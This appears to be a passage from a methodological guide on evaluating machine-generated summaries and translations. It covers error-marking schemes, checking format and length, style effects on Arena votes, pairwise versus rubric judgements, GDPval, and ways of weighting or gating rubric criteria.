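Much of this change seems to have come from using better raters. The researchers also had other professionals rate each passage from 0 to 6 without marking errors, and they too ranked all the human translations first. Crowd workers using the same scale ranked the freely paraphrased human translation fifth, perhaps because literal translations are easier to check. A team that can afford experts may therefore get a good ranking of systems from simple ratings. Error marking also shows what each system got wrong and requires raters to point to an error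 before lowering a score.

In the MQM results, counting only accuracy errors produced almost the same ranking as counting all errors. Human translators made far fewer mistranslations than the machines, but they added unsupported material more often, possibly to make the text read better. In English to German, the penalty for additions was about 0.07 points per passage for the human translations and about 0.03 for the machine translations.

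Even professionals differed in strictness. For Chinese to English, the strictest of the six raters gave an average of 6.27 error points per passage and the most lenient gave 3.50. Each rater judged all ten systems on the same documents, so a strict rater didn't put any one system at a disadvantage. If a strict rater judges Summary A and a lenient one judges Summary B, the comparison could be unfair.

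MQM is also expensive. The general guidelines estimate about one US dollar per passage with three raters, though this varies widely. Freitag and colleagues calculated that a reliable ranking would require about 950 ratings per system for English to German and about 3,700 for Chinese to English.

### A simpler way to mark errors

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) made the task quicker in *Error Span Annotation* (ESA) by dropping the error categories. Raters highlight errors as minor or major, then give the passage an overall score from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first should help raters remember them when they choose the score.

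The overall score also avoids two weaknesses of adding up error points. If a passage and its translation are both repeated, the error points double, although the quality is the same. A single mistake can also affect several words. In one of the study's examples, a system translated "entered" as if it meant typing something in, which made both the main verb and the auxiliary verb wrong in German. The rater marked two errors but still gave the sentence 70.

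Raters learn to use the scale from practice sentences. In one set, the German original means "The dog ran outside". The translation "The dog walked outside" has a minor error and scores 80. "The dog stayed inside" has a major error and scores 20, while "The walked outside", which leaves out the dog, scores 5. MQM, by contrast, deducts 5 points for a major error whether it reverses the meaning or removes the subject.

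Kocmi and colleagues compared ESA with MQM on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and a human translator, using WMT's earlier MQM results as the standard. ESA and a new round of MQM each ranked 94.9% of the 78 pairs of translators in the same order as the standard. ESA raters took about 34 seconds per passage and MQM raters about 49. The MQM specialists also earned twice as much per hour, so an ESA judgement cost roughly a third as much as an MQM judgement.

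The evidence on agreement is weaker. Scores from two groups of ESA raters had a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.28 for two groups of MQM raters, but the MQM groups had used different software and seen the translations in a different order. When the same people rated the same passages again two months later, ESA raters' scores were more consistent than MQM raters' on one measure of correlation and less consistent on another. Only 29% of the errors MQM raters marked the second time overlapped with those they had marked before. Raters may agree that one translation is better than another but disagree about where the errors are.

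Raters also missed errors that should have been obvious. The researchers replaced part of some translations with random words, producing sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". ESA raters gave the damaged version a lower score than the original 86% of the time, but they highlighted the damage only 56% of the time. MQM raters highlighted it 76% of the time. ESA's score therefore seems more reliable than its list of errors, and a developer who wants to know which claims are false may still need MQM, the slower method.

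ESA also provided some support for the MQM points. Its raters had both marked errors and given an overall score, so the study could calculate which weights best predicted that score. The best weights were 4.8 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, very close to the five to one that Freitag and colleagues had chosen for a different reason. These weights suit general translation, but nobody has shown that they suit borrowers reading a library notice.

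WMT now uses ESA for most of its human evaluation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 15 language pairs, 13 rated with ESA and two with MQM. Human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic scores for all but one language pair, yet human raters placed it considerably lower than the best systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall.

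A newer version of ESA shows raters several translations of the same document side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested it with professional English-to-Japanese translators. Showing three translations at once reduced the time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds and the average difference between two raters' scores from 20 to 17 points out of 100. Raters also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9. They may have stopped marking doubtful errors or read less carefully. WMT (2026) announced that it would use this method for its 2026 evaluation.

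### Long summaries

Checking a long summary against a long source takes so much time that most researchers don't do it. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on summaries of at least 150 words and found that 73% did not have people evaluate the summaries. Of the 44 that did, 37 had raters judge each summary as a whole.

The researchers compared this with clause-by-clause checking on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Three people rated each summary as a whole, and three people marked each clause as supported or not. The table gives the typical spread between raters, measured as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale:

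| Source | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with models prevented from copying long phrases | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Clause-by-clause scores were closer together in every case but, as with the Pyramid method, raters can give similar scores without agreeing about every clause. For the stories, the whole-summary ratings also came from an earlier study with different raters. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, so the main benefits of checking clauses are more precise scores and a record of where the errors are.

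To save time, raters can check only some of the clauses. When Krishna and colleagues used a random half of each summary's clauses, the scores ranked summaries much as the full scores did, with a correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, but the spread between raters rose by 30% to 40%. For biomedical articles, checking 30% of the clauses or fewer gave a wider spread than rating the whole summary. Giving each rater a different random half worked better than giving everyone the same one.

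Partial checking works for comparing systems that make many errors, but it is a poor way to approve a single summary. A rater who checks four of Summary A's eight claims at random has a 50% chance of missing the error about the roof. If three raters each check their own random four, there is still a 12.5% chance that all of them miss it.

Krishna and colleagues also tested whether highlighting relevant sentences in the source helps raters. They planted errors in 50 summaries of stories and left another 50 unchanged. Raters judged 93% of the claims correctly without highlights and 92% with them, even when the researchers had chosen the highlights by hand. Highlights chosen by software saved time on the first few claims but not overall, because raters got to know the story as they worked.

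Highlights are least useful when a claim has no support, since there is no right passage to highlight. To mark a claim as absent, a rater has to be confident it appears nowhere in the source. Most of the raters searched for keywords and their synonyms, and almost all said they needed to read the whole document first.

### Getting help from a model

A language model can also suggest a verdict. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that automatic systems still had difficulty detecting translation errors accurately, so a person needs to check what they find. But that person may simply accept the suggestion.

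For UniSumEval, Lee and colleagues gave raters three levels of help with checking sentences. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.28 with highlighted passages alone, 0.55 with a model's verdict added, and 0.63 with the model's reasons added as well. The increase could mean that the help made raters more accurate, or that they were all copying the model's answer.

Lee and colleagues argue that raters didn't accept the model's verdicts blindly, because they rejected 19% of the errors it reported. But raters found errors in only 2.6% of the sentences the model had approved. The model may have missed very few errors, or raters may have checked approved sentences less carefully. The model's verdicts matched 95% of UniSumEval's wrong labels (see the previous section), which makes it more likely that raters copied the model. This isn't conclusive, because a sentence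 that is hard for a model to judge may also be hard for a person working alone.

Min and colleagues tried to reduce copying by giving raters both sides of the argument. One copy of Llama 3.1 70B, the Advocate, argues that the source supports a sentence, and another, the Skeptic, argues that it doesn't and names the type of error. Both must cite numbered sentences in the source. A third copy, the Adjudicator, checks whether their evidence is in the source and whether their arguments follow the definition of accuracy. For example, it should reject an objection to a correct paraphrase. Raters see both arguments and the Adjudicator's report, which includes a provisional verdict.

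Two specialists then rechecked 624 sentences from this dataset, called MSumBench, and 624 from UniSumEval, discussing each sentence until they agreed. The original labels scored 93% for MSumBench and 80% for UniSumEval on a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to accurate and inaccurate sentences. Agreement between the original raters was about the same for both datasets, at 0.58 for MSumBench and 0.60 for UniSumEval, so it would not have revealed the difference in accuracy.

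The debate may not explain that difference, because the two datasets have different texts, summaries and raters. Raters given the debate also still saw a provisional verdict they could copy. A fairer test would randomly assign raters to check the same summaries with no help, with a single verdict or with a debate, and would include errors the model had missed. Until someone runs such a test, a cautious team could have raters record their own verdict before they see the model's, and count how often they change a correct answer to a wrong one.

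## Measuring format, length and style

The request for a summary of the library notice set limits of three bullet points and 40 words, and a program can check both instantly. It can also check whether an answer has the required headings or is valid JSON, a format for passing data between programs in which one missing bracket can make the whole answer unreadable. But a rater has to judge whether a table suits the content, whether the order of the points helps the reader and whether the tone fits, because a simple program can't.

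### What a program can check

Raters shouldn't count words. People miscount, and counting takes time they could use to look for invented details. A word-counting program costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time.

Someone still has to choose the counting rules. A program that splits text at spaces counts the three hyphens in Summary B as words and gets 32 instead of 29. Both counts are within the limit of 40, but 32 would exceed a limit of 30. The bullet rule is easier to get wrong. Summary A has no bullets, so it would pass a program that checks only for "at most three". The program also has to check that every line starts with a bullet. With that rule, B meets the stated format, while A fails on both bullets and length.

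If the summaries are going straight onto a display panel with three short lines, there's no reason to pay raters to read A. But if the library wants to know what its model does well, raters should still score A's content, because fixing the layout may be easier than teaching the model which facts matter.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a test called IFEval entirely from instructions that a program can check. It has 25 types of instruction, such as "answer with at most N words", "use exactly N bullet points" and "do not use any commas". They made the 541 prompts by attaching one to three randomly chosen instructions to each basic request, using a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then editing the results by hand. They avoided instructions like "write with a funny tone" because the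 standard for meeting them is unclear.

Even these checks can give the wrong answer. A model asked to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" may put the sentence in bold, and a program looking for the exact text will miss it because of the asterisks that mark bold type. IFEval therefore has a loose score as well as a strict one. For the loose score, the program also tries removing the asterisks, the first line (often "Sure, here it is:") and the last line, in every combination, and passes the answer if any version complies. This can pass answers that really fail, since an answer over its word limit may comply without its first line.

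On IFEval's strict score, GPT-4 followed 84% of the instructions but followed every instruction in only 77% of the prompts. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 56% and 43%. IFEval is now mainly of historical interest, because leading models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. Some of its instructions were always easy to follow, such as a 487-word limit on an answer that only has to say who built the first artificial ice rink.

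### Testing instructions with rubrics

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a test from Meta, uses rubrics to cover a wider range of instructions, including tone and style. Specialists wrote 1,645 prompts and a rubric of up to 20 yes-or-no criteria for each. Some prompts give six or more instructions at once. Others depend on instructions from earlier in a conversation, or from the system prompt, where a developer sets rules for the whole conversation. The team kept only prompts on which a model had failed.

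OpenAI's o3-mini model checks each criterion separately, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. GPT-5 had the highest average in the study, at 77.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 74.7%. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 63.8%.

All-or-nothing scoring makes these results look worse than counting individual criteria would. GPT-5 passed 86.9% of the prompts with many instructions at once, which had 7.44 criteria on average. If its failures were independent, it would need to meet about 98% of the individual criteria to get that score. Whether the stricter score is fairer depends on the use. A summary that breaks one of seven rules may still be readable, but software that expects exact JSON can't use an answer that is nearly right.

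The grader's mistakes also matter more under this rule, because one wrong "no" fails the whole answer. On a separate set of answers that people had marked, o3-mini scored 0.72 out of 1 on F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Leaving some checks to a program would avoid some of these mistakes. He et al. publish a rubric for a list of hikes in the Ozarks, taken from the data they used to train their own grader. It includes checks that there are five to eight hikes, that the times are in the form "Xhrs Xmins", and that the hikes run from shortest to longest. A program can do all three once it has found the headings and times.

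### Judging layout and tone

For the rest of format, a good question is about what the reader can do with the answer, such as "Can a borrower find the new due date without reading the whole summary?" Raters can test this by looking for the date, whereas "Is the layout clear?" leaves them to judge by personal taste. B probably passes the due-date test because the date has its own bullet, while in A it's in the middle of a paragraph.

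The same approach works for tables. If the notice gave opening hours for five branches, a rater could ask whether someone can find Hill Street's Saturday hours without reading about the other four branches. A table would help there, but it would clutter a summary of three facts. For tone, the library might ask whether a parent would find the wording appropriate for a cancelled children's event, a test that a row of cheerful emoji would fail.

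Order is harder to define without a reader in mind. In *Do Large Language Models understand how to be judges?*, Donati, Savino and Torroni drew on editors' practice to write criteria for news summaries. One requires the key points to follow the sequence of the original article. That may suit a news story, where the argument often depends on the sequence. But in the library notice, the new due date comes fifth. A summary that put it first would probably serve borrowers better, but it would lose marks on this criterion.

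This study suggests that model graders can't yet safely replace people on these questions. In it, 24 models, none of them recent, scored 50 Italian summaries on five criteria, including coherence, fluency and ordering. The models tended to give higher scores than the human expert, especially for fluency and coherence, and the best model's scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the expert's. Part of the gap could reflect personal taste, since there was only one expert.

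Google Cloud's *Summarization automatic evaluation metrics* has separate scores for accuracy, completeness and "adherence", which is whether a summary follows its instructions. To score adherence, a model turns each instruction into a yes-or-no question and answers it. Google warns that the model may misjudge instructions about grammar. It also advises developers to treat an odd question as a sign that their instruction was unclear, which is good advice for rubrics written by people too.

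### Length and conciseness

Without a criterion for length, a long summary gains credit for each extra fact and loses nothing for the time it takes to read. Raters may then make their own deductions, some for any summary over the limit and some only for padding. Three measures of length are in common use, and they can disagree:

| Measure | Question | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | Does it have at most 40 words? | No (52) | Yes (29) |
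| Target range | Does it have 30 to 40 words? | No | No, by one word |
| Conciseness | Is every word needed? | Debatable | Yes |

A word limit suits a display panel, where text that doesn't fit is useless. But it doesn't reward using the available space, so a summary as short as "Riverside Library will close" passes. A target range discourages summaries that short, but its minimum can encourage padding. For example, a summary one word too short could reach the range by adding "please".

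Conciseness needs a rater because someone has to judge which words are unnecessary. "Please note that the library will be closed for a period of time" is wordy, even though it is well under 40 words. A rater might cut "while the building is shut" from summary A, or keep it because it helps parents understand the cancellation. Without those five words, A still has 47, so a summary can be concise but too long for its purpose. The word count and the conciseness rating should therefore stay separate in the results.

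### Adjusting votes for style

Raters asked to score criteria separately may still let one criterion affect their judgement of another. In the coverage ratings described under completeness, scores rose with length, and much larger collections of votes show similar patterns for both length and layout. The largest collections come from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

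In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) estimated how much of each model's rank came from style. The analysis adjusted for four features of an answer: its length in tokens, and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. It used the same kind of formula as OpenAI's 2020 length correction, but with a term for each feature:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = q_1 - q_2 + \sum_f c_f z_f$$

The new symbols are z_f, the difference between the two answers in feature f, and c_f, the effect of that feature. LMSYS divided each difference by the two answers' total for that feature before putting the features on a common scale. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

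Length had the largest effect, at 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the other features. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the effect of lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to have more lists, so the votes aren't enough to fully separate their effects.

After the adjustment, the top model kept its place, but GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

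Arena later added the number of emoji and the tone. A language model sorted tone into five levels, from very negative to very positive. According to Arena's *Sentiment Control*, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the web search ranking would default to votes not adjusted for style, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026, after starting to count votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats, Arena also began correcting for the advantage of the answer on the left and the advantage of models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. In July 2026, its main text ranking was still available both with and without style control.

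### Bias or good presentation?

One view is that these preferences are a bias to remove. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, had a language model score the factual accuracy of both answers in 128,317 Arena comparisons, on a scale from 0 to 10. Accuracy mattered most overall, but mainly at the low end of the scale. A user with average tastes would choose an answer scoring 7 over one scoring 3 in 73% of comparisons, but a perfect answer over one scoring 7 in only 57%. With accuracy equal, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 60% of the time. By these estimates, an answer scoring 7 would win slightly more than half the time against a perfect answer that was one standard deviation shorter but otherwise similar.

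This may be less of a distortion than it looks, because the accuracy score doesn't measure completeness. Some of the longer answers may have won because they told users more of what they wanted to know. LMSYS similarly notes about its own analysis that explaining the reasoning makes an answer longer and may also make it better.

The opposing view is that good layout is part of a good answer. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) cites a review of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they read or watched. The studies used teaching materials, so they don't show that the same cues help someone choose between two chatbots' answers. But they make it unreasonable to assume that a preference for headings is always superficial.

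Zilinskas and colleagues also analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Arena. Answers with more bold text won more often, even after the researchers adjusted for length, vocabulary and other features. The pattern also appeared in requests for summaries, but the researchers identified those by keywords and treat the result as exploratory. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

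After an adjustment for formatting, the ranking matched all seven independent tests of ability in the comparison slightly less well, although none of the differences was statistically clear. If formatting merely misled voters, the adjustment should have improved the match. This is weak evidence either way, because tests of science, maths and programming are poor measures of whether an answer is easy to use.

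Users also disagree about how answers should be presented. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that adding a table helps an answer on average, but that 42% of users would prefer it without one. They also estimate that about 46% dislike emoji and 9% prefer shorter answers. A ranking adjusted for average preferences will be wrong for many of these users, and so will an unadjusted one. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which at least shows how much a model's place depends on the adjustment.

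Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the layout but not the words. The library could run a small one by showing B's three sentences as bullets to half of its raters and as a paragraph to the other half. If the bullets raised B's accuracy score, that would be bias, since both versions make the same claims. If borrowers found the due date faster in the bullets, raters should credit the layout under a separate criterion. Both could happen at once. In the meantime, raters can judge accuracy and completeness from plain text and see the original layout only when they answer questions about it. Length can't be hidden without changing the content, which is one more reason to have raters check individual facts.

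## Choosing how raters answer and combining the answers

Answering yes-or-no questions about individual facts is only one way to judge a summary. Raters can also place it on an anchored scale, choose the better of two summaries, or pick the best and worst from a small set. The resulting numbers mean different things:

| Form of answer | What the number means | Common failures | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
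| Anchored scale | Where the answer stands against written descriptions | Raters differ in strictness, or bunch their scores in the middle | One judgement per answer, plus training | Qualities that vary by degree, such as coherence |
| Yes-or-no criteria | The share of criteria that the answer meets | Near matches, and criteria that nearly every answer meets | Someone has to write the criteria, and raters answer many questions | Facts, rules and finding out what to fix |
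| Pairwise comparison | How often one answer beats another | Ties, a pull towards longer answers, and no absolute level | Quick judgements, but many possible pairs | Ranking similar systems |
| Best and worst of a set | How often raters pick the answer as best or worst | No absolute level, and no order for the answers in between | Fewer judgements, but more to read for each | Ranking many short answers |

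### Personal standards

Differences in raters' personal standards affect scales the most. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, individual experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5. A score of 3 was therefore above average for the strictest expert and below average for the most lenient. One expert gave extreme scores (1 or 5) to 10% of the items, while another gave them to 81%.

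A team can correct for differences in how raters use the scale by subtracting each rater's average from their scores and dividing by their standard deviation. This works only if all the raters saw answers of about the same quality. Otherwise, a rater who happened to get the worst summaries will look strict, and the correction will raise those summaries' scores.

The number of points on the scale may matter too. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items on three numerical scales, one scale at a time and in random order. Their scores agreed best with those of language models on the scale from 0 to 5. This helps anyone planning to replace human raters with a model, but it doesn't show that people's scores are most accurate on that scale.

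Comparisons avoid some of these problems, because a strict rater and a lenient one can both prefer Summary B. In the aesthetics study, individual experts' rankings correlated with the group's ranking at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared items, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored them. But the experts had different standards for ties. Some never declared one and others declared them in up to 26% of comparisons. Those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group. Instructions should therefore define a tie, for example as a pair in which the rater couldn't defend either choice.

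### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score θ and assumes that the chance of answer i beating answer j is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

Suppose the library adds a Summary C, "Riverside Library will close", and collects 30 votes on each pair. A beats B by 20 votes to 10, B beats C by 20 to 10, and A beats C by 24 to 6. If the strengths e^θ of A, B and C are 4, 2 and 1, the model predicts that A gets 4/(4 + 2), or two thirds, of the votes against B. It predicts the same share for B against C, and 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, for A against C. These predictions match the votes exactly. Taking logarithms of the strengths and shifting the resulting scores to add up to zero gives 0.69 for A, 0 for B and −0.69 for C. Real votes rarely fit the model exactly, so software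 searches for the scores that make the observed votes most probable.

The model can also predict results for pairs that nobody has compared. From the votes on A against B and B against C alone, it would have predicted that A beats C 80% of the time. Raters judging ten summaries can therefore skip many of the 45 possible pairs. OpenAI's 2020 reward model and its correction for length both used a version of this formula.

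Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so three excellent summaries and three terrible ones could get the same scores of 0.69, 0 and −0.69. The scores can also hide conflicting preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 20 votes to 10, every summary wins half its votes and all three score zero. The basic formula doesn't handle ties, so a team has to leave them out, count them as half a win for each side or use an extended version of the model.

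Asking raters to pick the best and worst of a set collects several comparisons at once. If a rater reads four summaries and picks A as the best and D as the worst, then A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D. Those two choices settle five of the six pairs, all except B against C. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) compared this method with a rating scale for judging how positive or negative words and phrases were. With the same total number of annotations, separate groups of raters produced more similar rankings when they picked the best and worst.

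The advantage is less certain for summaries. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) tested best-and-worst choices and a rating scale for judging accuracy, and measured how well system scores from one half of the judgements matched those from the other half. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the agreement was 0.88 for best-and-worst choices and 0.46 for the rating scale. On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, it was 0.90 for best-and-worst choices and 0.93 for the rating scale. Systems trained on the BBC collection are known for inventing details, so the differences between them may have been large enough to show up on any scale.

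### The same answers judged in different forms

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested three forms on translations of news. The same three professional translators judged each translation in every form. They marked errors with MQM (the system of error categories and severities described under accuracy) in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or simply chose the better of two on a five-point scale. Agreement about which translation was better, on Krippendorff's alpha, was:

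| Languages | Marking errors, one translation | Marking errors, side by side | Choosing the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Asking raters to choose the better of two translations barely improved agreement over asking them to mark errors in each translation separately. Agreement improved more when raters saw the translations side by side and also had to mark the errors. One reason is that raters often overlooked an error in one translation that they had marked in another. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, raters marked the same words in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% if they saw them together.

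Marking errors in each translation separately produced ties on about 7% of passages, compared with 16% to 19% for choosing the better translation. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean greater precision, because overlooking an error in one of two equally good translations makes them appear to differ in quality.

Choosing was about a third cheaper than marking errors. It ranked the two systems in the same order as MQM for nine of the ten pairs tested, and its result for the tenth was not statistically significant. A team that only needs to know which system is better could save money by leaving out the error marking. However, the translators marked errors separately in 2023 and did the other two tasks in 2024, so some of the improvement in consistency could come from experience.

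*JudgmentBench* compared pairwise choices with rubrics in a field where quality is harder to define. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good or intermediate documents for 30 legal tasks. This gave them an intended quality order that didn't depend on either method of judging. For each task, a lawyer either scored three documents with a rubric written by legal experts or compared three documents in pairs. Fifty-one lawyers took part.

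Lawyers picked the document with the higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubric scores ranked it higher 54.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score. When the researchers combined all the lawyers' judgements on each task, the ranking from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, and the ranking from rubrics only 0.15. If each lawyer has a two-thirds chance of being right and they judge independently, a large group will almost always get the order right. Adding lawyers who use a rubric only makes the estimate of the rubric's ranking more precise, and that ranking may be wrong.

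But the document intended to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. The researchers had Claude rewrite the weaker document in some pairs to make it longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs, and the excellent document's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer raises the excellent document's share as much as being shorter lowers it, it would win about 57% of the time if the two documents were equally long. That is much closer to the 54.2% for rubrics, although the figures come from different sets of documents and length may have affected the rubric scores too. The longer documents may also have contained more useful analysis.

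The rubrics were part of the problem. In about three quarters of single-criterion comparisons, documents of different intended quality got the same number of points. Criteria that separated the documents better might have done much better, so the poor results are evidence against these rubrics more than against rubrics in general. Even these rubrics showed which criteria a document failed.

### GDPval: blind comparisons by professionals

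OpenAI used pairwise comparisons for GDPval, a test of how well models do professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work.

For 220 of these tasks, OpenAI had other members of the same occupation judge the results. Each grader received the request, any reference files and two or more pieces of work, without being told whether a model or a human professional had produced each piece. Graders ranked the work and gave detailed reasons, which took more than an hour per comparison on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, making nine comparisons per task for each model. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models, matched or beat the human professional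 47.6% of the time.

Graders could sometimes have guessed whose work they were grading. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. The researchers removed model names from the file names but left the work itself unchanged because changing its style would have changed what the graders were judging.

To measure agreement, the researchers gave each judgement a value H of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the human's. The agreement between two graders was

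$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Average agreement was 70.8%. For comparison, graders who picked at random from the three results would score about 56%.

An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the human experts 65.7% of the time, about five points less than the experts agreed with each other. Its margin over random picking was only about two thirds of theirs. It agreed less with people about work from OpenAI's more capable models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automated grading, some because the grader had no internet access or could run only one programming language, and still recommends using human experts.

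Later researchers have used model graders on GDPval anyway, because human experts are expensive. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI produces per unit of energy, used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare models' work with that of human professionals. Gemini's decisions matched those of human experts in 23 of 32 cases (72%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 85%.

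A lost comparison doesn't show whether the losing work was usable. OpenAI therefore asked other experts to rate a sample of the work with which GPT-5 had lost. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human's work. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covered wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. In another 23%, the new experts thought GPT-5's work was better. Adding a short scale like this to a comparison takes little extra work and measures absolute quality, which the comparison alone doesn't.

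### Weighted averages

If a rubric has several criteria, someone has to decide whether to combine the results. The simplest method is a weighted average, as in the formula in the first section. On the measures worked out earlier, Summary A scores 0.889 for weighted completeness and 0.875 for accuracy, and Summary B scores 0.778 and 1. The winner depends on the weights:

| Weights | Summary A | Summary B |
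|---|---|---|
| 70% completeness, 30% accuracy | 0.885 | 0.844 |
| 50% completeness, 50% accuracy | 0.882 | 0.889 |

Summary A scores higher whenever completeness has more than about 53% of the weight. Nobody at the library could give a good reason for choosing 55% over 50%, so it is fair to call the two summaries about equally good on these measures.

The raters' rules can matter more than the weights. If the library gives A no credit for the reopening date, A's scores fall to 0.722 and 0.75. B then scores higher on both measures, so it wins whatever the weights are. Leaving out "expected" would then count against A twice, and the library should decide whether it wants that.

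Giving every criterion equal weight is also a choice, and it can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers to a question about the capital of France. The wrong answer scores higher because it has a heading and a friendly closing, each of which counts as much as naming Paris. Overlapping criteria also distort the weights, because they count the same quality more than once. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) includes a measure of this duplication, based on how similar pairs of criteria are in meaning.

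### Gates and separate reports

In a weighted average, strengths can make up for any weakness. But a medical summary that gives the wrong dose shouldn't score well just because it covers every other detail. A gate prevents this by failing any answer that breaks a particular rule, whatever its other scores. With a gate against unsupported claims, Summary A fails because of the word "roof", and B passes.

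*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of AI programming agents, has both gates and a milder rule called a blocker, which caps the score. With a result cᵢ and weight wᵢ for each criterion, and a cap κ, the score is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any gate fails} \\ \min\left(\sum_i w_i c_i,\ \kappa\right) & \text{if a blocker fails but no gate does} \\ \sum_i w_i c_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

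The gates cover conditions that a project's maintainers would never compromise on, such as leaving its existing tests unchanged. If the library treated unsupported claims as a blocker with a cap of 0.60, Summary A would score 0.60 instead of 0.885 at 70% completeness. It would then score below Summary B (0.844) but still above a summary that was mostly wrong.

Designers of tests disagree about how much should depend on a gate. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, gives zero to any answer that fails a mandatory criterion. An answer that passes all the mandatory criteria starts at 0.40 and can earn up to 0.60 more from less important ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a slightly more forgiving rule, under which an answer gets zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

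A gate can fail a good answer because of one mistaken judgement. Suppose a rater wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims. An accurate summary with eight claims then has a 34% chance of failing, because 1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34. The library could have a second rater confirm each failure and reserve the gate for errors that would send someone to the wrong place or on the wrong day. *KWBench* ties each mandatory criterion to a specific failure with a practical consequence. Checking for such a failure is a useful test of any proposed gate, because people who disagree about the ideal answer may still agree that a particular mistake would do harm.

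Evaluators often don't need to combine the criteria. For 50 notices, the library could report average completeness, the share of summaries with an unsupported claim and the share that break the word limit. Someone choosing a system for the display panel could then reject the one that writes too much, while someone choosing for emails might accept it. *DeliverBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long professional projects, mixes these methods. Graders check its fatal gates separately, and the gates don't count toward the average.

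### Where the weights come from

One way to find weights is to work backwards from people's overall judgements. The library could show borrowers many pairs of summaries, ask which they prefer, and fit a formula such as

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b_1 \Delta_{\text{completeness}} + b_2 \Delta_{\text{accuracy}}$$

where p is the probability of preferring the first summary and each Δ is the difference between the two summaries' scores. The fitted values b₁ and b₂ show how much each criterion influenced the borrowers. If they were evenly split between A and B, for example, A's lead of 0.111 in completeness would have to balance B's lead of 0.125 in accuracy, which gives completeness 53% of the weight. The researchers behind Error Span Annotation used overall scores in a similar way to check the points for major and minor translation errors.

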